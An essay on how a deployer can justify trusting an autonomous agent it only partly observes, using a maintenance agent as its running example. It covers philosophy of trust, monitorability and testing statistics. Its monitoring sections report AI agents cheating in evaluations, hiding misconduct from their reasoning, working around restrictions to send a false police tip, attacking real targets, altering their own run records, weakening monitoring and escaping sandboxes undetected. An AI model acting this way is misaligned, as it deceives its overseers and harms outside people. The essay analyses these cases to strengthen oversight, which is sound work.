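# When a Deployer Can Justifiably Trust an Agent It Cannot Fully Observe

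## What it means to trust an agent you can only partly observe

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Its deployer is the person or organisation that decides what it may do in real use. A deployer usually sees only part of what the agent does, and little of why, but still has to decide how closely to check it. Philosophers have studied this problem as one of trust, mostly in people, while engineers and statisticians have studied it in terms of failure rates and the evidence for them.

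Suppose a maintenance agent makes 1,000 changes a week to a company's computer systems, such as installing updates, editing settings and deleting old data. An engineer approves each change before it takes effect, at a cost of $5. An ordinary bad change, such as one that takes the payment page down for an afternoon, costs the company $50,000. A rare disaster, such as losing the customer database and its backups, would cost $50 million. Approvals cost $5,000 a week, or $260,000 a year, so one ordinary bad change costs as much as ten weeks of approvals, and one disaster would cost as much as about 192 years of them. The agent has done well so far, and someone asks the deployer to stop requiring approval for each change.

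The approvals never gave the company a full view of what the agent does. If an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, $5 buys five minutes. People under that sort of pressure take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports, for example, that experienced developers overseeing coding agents treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its automatic tests. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a human "in the loop" is no real control if that person gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the change has taken effect. So the company already trusts the agent to some extent, and the proposal is to trust it more.

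The proposal also changes who is trusting the agent. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes the trust of a developer, who can inspect and reject what an agent produces, from that of an organisation whose systems depend on the agent's behaviour. Once the approvals end, nobody in the company can inspect and reject the agent's work as that developer could.

### Trust, reliance and luck

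According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some extra factor. Proposals for this factor include goodwill, commitment and moral integrity. Relying on something means planning on the assumption that it will happen, as when someone relies on an alarm clock to go off. A clock that fails only disappoints its owner, but a friend who fails may have betrayed someone, and the philosopher Annette Baier took this possibility of betrayal to be what separates trust from reliance. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the debate over whether machines can be trusted. Some hold that talk of trusting software is a category mistake because software has no goodwill, while others still use the word "trust" but give it a less demanding meaning.

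A deployer has a practical reason to care about something like an agent's motives, even if it leaves the dispute over the word "trust" unsettled. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes reliance as prediction from past performance, with no active thought about motives. That works for a clock, which keeps the same time whether or not anyone is looking. But the maintenance agent's past performance all comes from a period when an engineer looked at every change, and whether the pattern holds afterwards may depend on what the agent is aiming at. The deployer can consider those aims without supposing that the agent has feelings or owes anyone loyalty. Warranted trust can therefore be defined without the moral ingredient, as reliance on an agent backed by good evidence that the agent is fit for that reliance.

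A company can get a good outcome without having had good evidence for trusting its agent. Suppose each change carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of the $50 million disaster. Over a year's 52,000 changes, the expected loss is $26 million, yet the chance of no disaster is about 59%. A company that dropped its approvals on a whim would therefore probably avoid a disaster that year, and its decision would look wise.

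The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust "justified" when it rests on good evidence and "well-grounded" when the trustee really is trustworthy. Either can occur without the other. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a patient who trusts an excellent physician merely because the physician is a remote friend of the patient's sister-in-law. The treatment goes well, but the same habit would lead the patient to trust a charlatan just as readily. Conversely, a deployer may weigh good evidence carefully and still meet with disaster. Manzini and colleagues accept that actual trustworthiness is what matters in the end, but they use the evidential sense because people can act only on evidence. They also treat justification as permission, so good evidence makes it reasonable for the company to end the approvals but does not oblige it to.

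### Trust as a reduced need to monitor

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, define trust by what the trusting party stops doing: to trust is to rely on something with little or no monitoring. They build on a distinction between simple trust, which is unmonitored reliance without any belief about trustworthiness, reflective trust, which is the belief by itself, and paradigmatic trust, which combines the two. In the best case the system's trustworthiness brings about a justified belief in it, and that belief is the reason why the person monitors less. (They reserve the word "warranted" for this causal link, a narrower use than the one above.)

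They illustrate this with four physicians who use a diagnostic system. The first has learned its error patterns and discussed its design with the engineers, and no longer checks it. The second also thinks well of the system, but only when it is supervised, and keeps checking. The third stops checking because the interface is pleasant and other doctors like it. The fourth is new to the system, has no view yet, and reasonably checks everything. The first and third behave identically, so their conduct alone doesn't show which of them has good grounds for trusting the system.

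Under the causal condition, a company that ends its approvals for the maintenance agent because it cannot hire enough engineers is monitoring the agent less but does not trust it any more than before. This is true even if the company has good evidence for trusting the agent, because that evidence played no part in the decision.

Ferrario and Loi also separate trust in an AI system from trust in the pair that the system forms with its user. A physician who understands the system catches some of its errors, so the pair can be more reliable than the system alone. Explanations help the pair by increasing scrutiny of the system rather than reducing monitoring. When engineers approve an agent's changes, the recorded outcomes therefore reflect the reliability of the pair, not of the agent alone. If the agent proposed 30 bad changes last year and the engineers stopped 29 of them, the company suffered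 one bad change, but all 30 matter when deciding whether to end the approvals.

Trust in this sense comes in degrees. *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) measures monitoring by what the trustor invests in it, such as hours of supervision valued at the supervisor's wage. The intensity of trust then depends on the planned monitoring, the expected chance of success and the stakes. If the company reviewed only one change in ten, its spending on monitoring would fall from $5,000 to $500 a week, and it would trust the agent much more, though still not completely.

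Critics in Durán and Pozzi's survey object that a calculated bet on good performance is only reliance, not trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether someone who monitors past a certain threshold trusts at all. A deployer can accept that "trust" may be the wrong word. A more serious problem is that the amount of monitoring shows how much the deployer trusts the agent, but not how much it should.

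### What justified confidence requires

Manzini and colleagues argue that an AI assistant deserves trust if it is competent at what it is supposed to do and aligned with the user's values and interests. Both conditions depend on the developer, who needs the skill and the motives to build such an assistant. A maintenance agent that misreads a settings file fails on competence, while one that switches off a failing alarm so that it can report its task complete may be competent but fails on alignment. A deployer that bought its agent from another firm relies on that firm's account of what the agent optimises for and which tests it has been through, and the firm's commercial interests may differ from the deployer's. Manzini and colleagues therefore look for evidence in the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside governance. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*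 (2026) gives a similar list for AI systems as sources of knowledge: competence, virtuous behaviour and falsifiability, which means roughly that a system's claims are open to being shown wrong.

These conditions describe an agent that deserves trust, but they don't settle how confident a deployer may be that a particular agent meets them. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) addresses that question using credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Let *c* be the deployer's credence at a given time that the agent is trustworthy, and let *r* be the objective probability that it is. Ferrario imagines many deployed copies of a system and defines *r* as the chance that, at that time, a copy still meets a minimum standard set by the system's designers. A credence is *vindicated* when *c* = *r*.

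A lucky guess can be vindicated, so justification needs more. For Ferrario a credence is justified if and only if a reliable assessment process caused it, and a process is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of credences that satisfy

|*c* − *r*| ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is a chosen tolerance. One way to score a single credence is 1 − |*c* − *r*|. A credence of 0.9 scores 0.98 if the true probability is 0.88, and only 0.6 if it is 0.5. The average score over many assessments, rescaled to reward a tighter tolerance, measures the process.

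Nobody knows the value of *r*. Ferrario treats it mainly as a theoretical device and suggests estimating it from a system's history of retraining and malfunction. The account is still useful to a deployer because it shifts attention from the verdict on one agent to the quality of the procedure behind it. For example, a safety team that has rated every agent 95% trustworthy, whether good or bad, has given no reason to believe its latest rating.

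Ferrario also ties every credence to a particular time, since a system can become less trustworthy as its surroundings change. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) addresses a small-scale version of the same problem, in which an agent may keep relying on a successful check after a later edit has invalidated it. In their formal account, justified reliance requires support for the claim itself, as well as current evidence and authority for the proposed change.

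### Must the deployer hold the reasons itself?

Under Ferrario's definition, a deployer can be justified in trusting an agent without being able to say why, as long as the process behind the deployer's confidence is reliable. Philosophers call such views externalist. Internalists, by contrast, hold that justification requires reasons the believer can give.

The dispute has a close counterpart in the study of algorithms. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, compares two definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. Under transparency, the person is justified if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at the output and the person has reason to accept that account. Under computational reliabilism, which Durán defends, the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. The grounds for calling the algorithm reliable lie outside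 it, in methods of testing, expert practice and scientific scrutiny. Opacity motivates this second view. *Grounds for trust* (2019) calls a process opaque to a person who lacks access to all the steps of its justification and cannot survey them, and no engineer can survey every step inside a large neural network.

Durán's main example is a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about 95% accuracy. Even an inspector who knew which facial measurements drove each verdict would have no reason to believe that the person pictured was a criminal. The example counts equally against trusting a success rate alone, so Durán treats reliability as a propensity to produce true results across an appropriate range of cases, not just a track record. Durán and Pozzi add that any tool for explaining an opaque system must itself be checked, which could lead to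 an infinite regress.

Computational reliabilism does not account for how much harm an algorithm's errors do, which is a serious weakness for judging the maintenance agent. Durán counts an algorithm as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. Durán and Pozzi describe a diagnostic system that still meets this standard after telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. Likewise, an agent that wiped the customer database once in a million changes could be right 99.9999% of the time. A deployer needs a standard that includes the severity of failures.

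The two camps agree on more than their labels suggest. Ferrario and Loi observe that an internalist can accept beliefs that rest on a reliable method, so long as the believer has evidence that the method is reliable. The camps disagree about methods whose reliability nobody has tested. It is hard to see how a company with $50 million at stake could rely on such a method, since it must answer to customers, insurers and perhaps a court. It seems sensible that the deployer need not follow the agent's inner steps but must have evidence about the process used to vouch for the agent. If an outside auditor vouches for the agent, the deployer needs evidence about the auditor.

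### Three kinds of failure

What counts as good evidence depends on how the agent might fail. Manzini and colleagues mention failures of capability and failures of goals. For a deployer, it is more useful to group failures by the evidence each kind calls for.

Random errors are slips that occur with a roughly stable probability and are mostly unrelated to one another. If the maintenance agent mistypes a setting in one change out of 50,000, the company can expect about one such mistake a year. Counting these errors is the right way to estimate their rate, and a longer count gives a better estimate.

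A systematic fault produces the same failure whenever certain conditions arise. The agent might mishandle every database of one old type, or every task scheduled for the hour when the clocks go back. The deployer learns almost nothing about such a fault from ten thousand successes in other conditions, so it needs evidence that its tests covered the conditions the agent will meet. A slightly wrong goal picked up in training is often a systematic fault too, since it can make the agent fail predictably and visibly.

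Deliberate misconduct requires a strategic agent, one that behaves well only while doing so serves its aims. Such an agent could make 52,000 faultless changes while approval is required, then make a harmful one in the first week without it. If the agent can tell when it is being observed, the deployer cannot rule this out by counting faultless changes or observing more of the agent's work. The deployer has to ask whether its safeguards would hold if the agent were working against them, or look for evidence of the agent's aims that the agent could not fake by behaving well.

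Bayes' rule, the basic law for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the contrast exact. Its odds form reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the deployer puts the odds that the agent is sound at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and the only alternative is a systematic fault. The agent then passes a test that sound agents pass 90% of the time and faulty ones 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. If the alternative is instead a strategic agent that recognises the test and behaves well during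 it, that agent also passes 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

Deployers can base their trust on four main kinds of support. A track record is the observed results of the agent's past operation, and it is most directly relevant to random error. In a sampling audit, people or tools closely examine a chosen part of the agent's work to judge the whole, including failures that went unnoticed at the time. A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards would prevent harm if the agent were trying to cause it. A safety case combines all these kinds of evidence in a structured argument that the agent is safe enough for a stated use.

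## Which parts of an agent's behaviour a deployer can see

All four kinds of support depend on what the deployer can observe. A track record that omits unnoticed failures makes an agent look better than it is, and a safeguard can't respond to an act nobody detects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies this problem as "monitorability". Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, by examining its actions, outputs and other evidence.

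For the maintenance agent, the evidence could come from the log of its actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, the computations inside its neural network, or the condition of the company's systems afterwards. Two measures help compare these sources. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a check detects a failure when one has occurred. *Delay of detection* is the time from a failure until a person or tool detects it.

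Sensitivity matters even when a check finds nothing. Let *s* be the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong. Silence then multiplies the odds that a failure has occurred by

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)

If a check never raises an alarm, this ratio is 1 and the absence of an alarm provides no evidence. Counts of detected failures need a similar correction. If reviewers who catch half of all bad changes find three, the agent probably made about six.

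The longer it takes anyone to react, the more an agent can do. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for the evaluation organisation METR, cites a case in which one of OpenAI's agents contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. An agent that makes 1,000 changes a week around the clock, or about six an hour, would have made about 17 over the whole period, only one or two of them before the alarm. Fast detection does little good if the company has nobody ready to act on it. And if the agent can delete the customer database in seconds, only a check that runs before the action takes effect is fast enough.

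### Actions and logs

A log of an agent's actions records which commands it ran, which files it changed, and when. Few companies could pay people to read all of this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one AI agent typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning.

A log shows the purpose of an action only indirectly. Copying the customer database to a new server might be a backup or a theft, and the log entry could look the same either way. The May 2026 AISI report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) concludes that monitoring actions alone provides a minimum of oversight for tasks where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but is not sufficient.

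People can also search a log long after the event. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched transcripts and found models that had reached the open internet during evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Even with a complete record, a deployer may not learn what an agent did until much later, because someone has to look for the evidence.

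It is hard to measure how much such a search misses, because doing so requires a set of failures found by other means. AISI attempted this in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, using a language model as a monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and comparing the results with examples that people had identified by hand. Cheating meant acting outside a task's scope or against its rules. Every model in the study tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. The hand-identified examples contain only cheating that people managed to recognise, so the monitor's true sensitivity may be lower than the comparison suggests.

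### Written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations proposed monitoring this text for signs of an intent to misbehave. They described the method as promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* later found that, in practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

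The advantage can be large. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 analysis of an OpenAI model, includes tests of the model as a monitor for sabotage. With a false alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 54% of the sabotage from actions alone and 99% when it could also read the other agent's reasoning. By the formula above, if the monitor raises no alarm, the odds of a hidden failure fall by roughly half when it sees only actions and by a factor of about a hundred when it also reads the reasoning.

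Suppose these rates applied to the 30 bad changes the maintenance agent proposed last year. Without the engineers, the action-only monitor would miss about 14, at a cost of about $700,000, and the other monitor would probably miss none. But the rates come from tests of sabotage. An agent that misreads a settings file has no bad intention to write down, so access to its reasoning might help much less.

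Written reasoning is also incomplete. In AISI's cheating study, when models cheated, they often did not mention it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action in question. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though AISI says some may have misunderstood the rules.

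Even detailed reasoning can mislead a monitor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its test. In simulated replications, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's reasoning could have mistaken a real attack for an exercise.

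The agent has some influence over its reasoning transcript because it writes the text, and the developer controls who can read it. AISI, a government institute, left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of its cheating analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. An ordinary company that buys an agent may well see less than AISI does.

### Internal states

A neural network computes with large arrays of numbers called activations. Researchers can examine these for patterns that correspond to a property of interest, for example with a linear probe, a simple statistical test for one such pattern. Unlike an agent's written reasoning, its activations are not composed for a reader, so they might reveal something that the text leaves out. AISI's May report notes that developers have started to use linear probes in some products. More advanced methods are still experimental and, according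 to the report, not mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

The main difficulty is knowing what the patterns in a model's internal states mean. A critic writing as cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* how Anthropic assesses whether a model internally treats a situation as a test. An investigator with tools for reading internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect this awareness to a concrete choice by the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

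The critic objects that Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear how common this awareness is, and that the company gives little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour. More generally, the score depends on the tools, the investigator and the judge, so a deployer would need evidence of how reliable each one is. Durán and Pozzi warned about this regress in connection with tools for explaining opaque systems.

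Design changes could make internal states more important and harder to read. Current systems store memories and exchange messages in text. The May report warns that future systems may store memories as vectors, which are lists of numbers, or keep changing their own weights between deployments. An engineer can use the maintenance agent's notes to itself while they are in English, but would first need a reliable way to interpret them if they were stored as vectors.

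### Effects in the world

A deployer can also look at the effects of an agent's actions, such as a payment page going down or a customer complaining. These effects are direct evidence of harm, and they often reach people and systems outside the agent's control. In one example from AISI's cheating study, a configuration error had made a task impossible. The model persisted, and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. This triggered a security alert but caused no damage.

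Other failures have no visible effect for a long time. If the maintenance agent breaks the nightly backups in March, the company may find out only when it needs a backup in September. An agent can also delay discovery, for instance by switching off the alarm that would have reported a fault. Sometimes the people who see an effect don't know that an agent caused it.

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes several unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One of the actions was a false tip to a real police department (O'Keefe and Winter, *Suspicious Minds*, 2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip in July to a Philadelphia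 police site about unsolved murders, and it ended up as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police saw the effect of this action long before they learned its cause. The two months include the time Anthropic took both to notice the tip and to report it, so detection alone may have taken less time. An agent working at the maintenance agent's pace could make about 8,700 changes in two months. The developer is also not always the first to notice. O'Keefe and Winter reported in November that independent researchers had only recently discovered a May attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems.

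Anthropic called the impact of its models' actions minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that automatically flags attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI introduced real-time monitoring after an incident of its own. Such a system can remove the delay for the actions it recognises but does nothing about those it misses, so the deployer still has to know its sensitivity.

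### Changes in monitorability during 2026

AISI based its May report on a literature review, its own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities. The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI's summary of the findings, says that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems. However, they rely on properties that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text.

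The experts disagreed about whether future models will reason entirely in their internal states, and about whether monitoring actions, along with safeguards that block or reverse suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. The second dispute matters more to a deployer. If these measures are enough, the deployer could be safe even if it could no longer see the agent's reasoning. Otherwise, it would need stronger evidence about the agent's aims before letting it act.

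By December the institute had more measurements, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than they had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), gives the main figures. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

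A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down might also plan misconduct without leaving a trace in its text. However, both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and a model that can solve mathematics problems may not be equally able to plan sabotage.

The September analysis of GPT-6 Astra used a wider range of tasks and reached a similar but very uncertain result. It estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The central estimate was about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour, compared with a central estimate of 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra had scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the suite contained too few hard tasks to locate its limit. The analysts therefore added ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks and assumed that the model would fail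 them all. The central estimate rises to 2.5 hours if that assumption is dropped, and falls to about a minute and a half if it is kept but the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%. The increase since GPT-5.5 looks real, but its size depends heavily on how one measures it.

AISI also instructed models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave out such content in ordinary use, without such instructions.

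In another experiment, on monitors that see only actions, researchers asked models to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor therefore flagged at most 55% of Mythos 5.2's attempts. Many of the earlier models' attempts may have failed, so their lower figure does not show that the monitor flagged more of them. Some of the increase may come from greater skill at escaping rather than from attempts being harder to detect.

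The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The 45% is therefore not the chance that a deployer's own agent will escape.

Developers have reported similar trends. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as describing a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines possible causes. Models that predict text better after their initial training tend to reason better without writing out the steps, and later training by trial and reward can increase their control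 over what they write. The paper calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is difficult to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. The company with the maintenance agent therefore needs to retest its monitor's sensitivity whenever the developer replaces the underlying model. A monitor that caught 99% of failures in last year's version may catch far fewer in this year's, and the company would see only a drop in alarms.

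### Records that an agent can alter

Rein observes, however, that the incidents of 2026 left a lot of evidence in written reasoning, logs and other records, which made them much easier to notice. Current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. This is encouraging, but the sample is biased because it would not include an incident that left no traces.

Rein mainly argues that records help against a hostile agent only if the agent cannot interfere with them. A deployer should therefore treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display them as critical to security. Ifeng reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent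 had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Anthropic's case studies of misaligned behaviour also include an agent that altered records.

Suppose the maintenance agent has administrator rights on the server that stores its log. A sound agent would leave a clean log, but so would a dishonest one that deleted the incriminating entries. If the dishonest agent could always do this, the company could not use a clean log to tell which agent it had. To prevent this, the company could send each entry, as it is made, to a machine the agent cannot reach, and compare the entries with records kept by the databases and networks the agent works on. A change that appears in those records but not in the agent's log would itself be a reason for alarm.

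## What a record of past operation can prove

The company can count the maintenance agent's failures from a log that the agent cannot alter. A long run without failures is the most familiar reason for trusting a worker or a machine, and the company can use it to calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. For ordinary bad changes, that limit becomes low enough to be useful within a year, but no single company will ever have a long enough record to set a useful limit for a disaster that might happen once in ten million changes.

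### The rule of three

Let *p* be the agent's failure rate, here the probability that one change is bad. Suppose this probability is the same for every change, and that the outcome of one change has no bearing on the next. The chance that *n* changes in a row all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so we can look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

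(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After *n* independent actions without failure, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

For the maintenance agent, establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean changes, or 30 weeks. A bound of 1 in 10 million takes 30 million clean changes, or about 577 years. Each approval costs the company $5. Ordinary bad changes would cost an average of $5 per change if they happened at a rate of 1 in 10,000, as would the $50 million disaster at a rate of 1 in 10 million. The company could therefore find out in 30 weeks whether ordinary bad changes justify the approvals, but it can't find out whether disasters do.

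*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the "95%" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, since that probability would also depend on what the company believed beforehand. The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower.

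A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and a second raises it to about 6.3/*n*. With one bad change on record, the company would need about 47 weeks to support the claim that took 30 weeks with none. It can't avoid this by discarding the failure and restarting the count, because if it keeps restarting, it will eventually get a clean run by luck. An agent that fails once in 10,000 changes makes a bad change every ten weeks on average, but it will still complete a clean run of 30 weeks after about 191 weeks on average, with many failures before then.

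Which failures the company should count also depends on whether it is assessing the agent alone or the agent and engineers together. The agent proposed 30 bad changes last year, and one got past the engineers. Counting only that one gives an upper bound of about 1 in 11,000 on the failure rate of the agent and engineers together, while the bound for the agent alone has to include all 30 and is about 1 in 1,300.

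### Correcting for failures that nobody notices

So far the calculation has treated every failure as one that somebody would notice. If the company's checks have sensitivity *d*, a change leads to a *noticed* failure with probability *pd*, and a record without noticed failures limits only this product. Putting *pd* in place of *p* in the derivation gives *pd* ≈ 3/*n*, or

*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*)

If the checks catch half of all bad changes, the company needs 60 clean weeks rather than 30 to reach a bound of 1 in 10,000. If they catch a tenth, it needs 300 weeks, or almost six years. *d* is uncertain, and a company that guesses 90% when the true value is 30% will report a bound three times too low. It is safer to use a sensitivity that the checks almost certainly exceed.

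An average sensitivity can also hide a kind of failure that the checks never catch. Suppose the company notices every payment outage but never tests its backups. Its record then gives a good bound on outages but none on broken backups, for which *d* is zero. Delayed detection also weakens the evidence. If a broken backup takes 26 weeks to be discovered, a clean record of 30 weeks contains only four weeks of evidence about backups.

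### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, in software whose failure could kill people. Civil aviation commonly required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

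In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test for such rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They take a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years for the first failure. In their worked example, telling this system reliably from one that is ten times worse takes three failures, or about 342 years.

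Reliability growth models project how a program's reliability will improve as testers fix each fault they find, but the testing time they predict can be impractically long. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the corresponding testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

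Littlewood and Strigini explain that improvement slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and do less for reliability. In test data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only evidence against that is more operation without failure.

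Their best-known result concerns forecasts. Suppose an observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, which Littlewood and Strigini represent with a particular "ignorance" prior, and then sees a system run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so after 30 clean weeks the probability of another 30 is only 50%. This is compatible with the rule of three, because a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 still allows one bad change every ten weeks, and an agent with that error rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean next 30 weeks.

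An agent's work is easier to speed up than a flight. A developer could run thousands of copies of the maintenance agent on simulated systems and reach 30 million changes in weeks. If 600 companies used the same version of the agent for similar tasks at the same pace, together they would reach that number in 50 weeks. But a person or program must judge whether each change was good. Paying engineers $5 a change to review them all would cost $150 million, three times the cost of the disaster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, accept that fast, cheap computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the results can recognise a failure.

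They also reject the common reading of their work that no one can ever demonstrate a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. When a requirement is stricter than testing can demonstrate, they see three honest choices: deploy with limited confidence, do not deploy, or openly accept a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and think technical evidence should not be overstated to justify it.

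### The evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars have since provided the largest test of this reasoning. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, gives the same figure. The most experienced developer at the time had logged about 1.3 million miles. The study concluded that test fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the necessary distances, so test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

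Ten years later, Waymo had released its cars to the public, and they had driven about as many miles as RAND's figure. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had.

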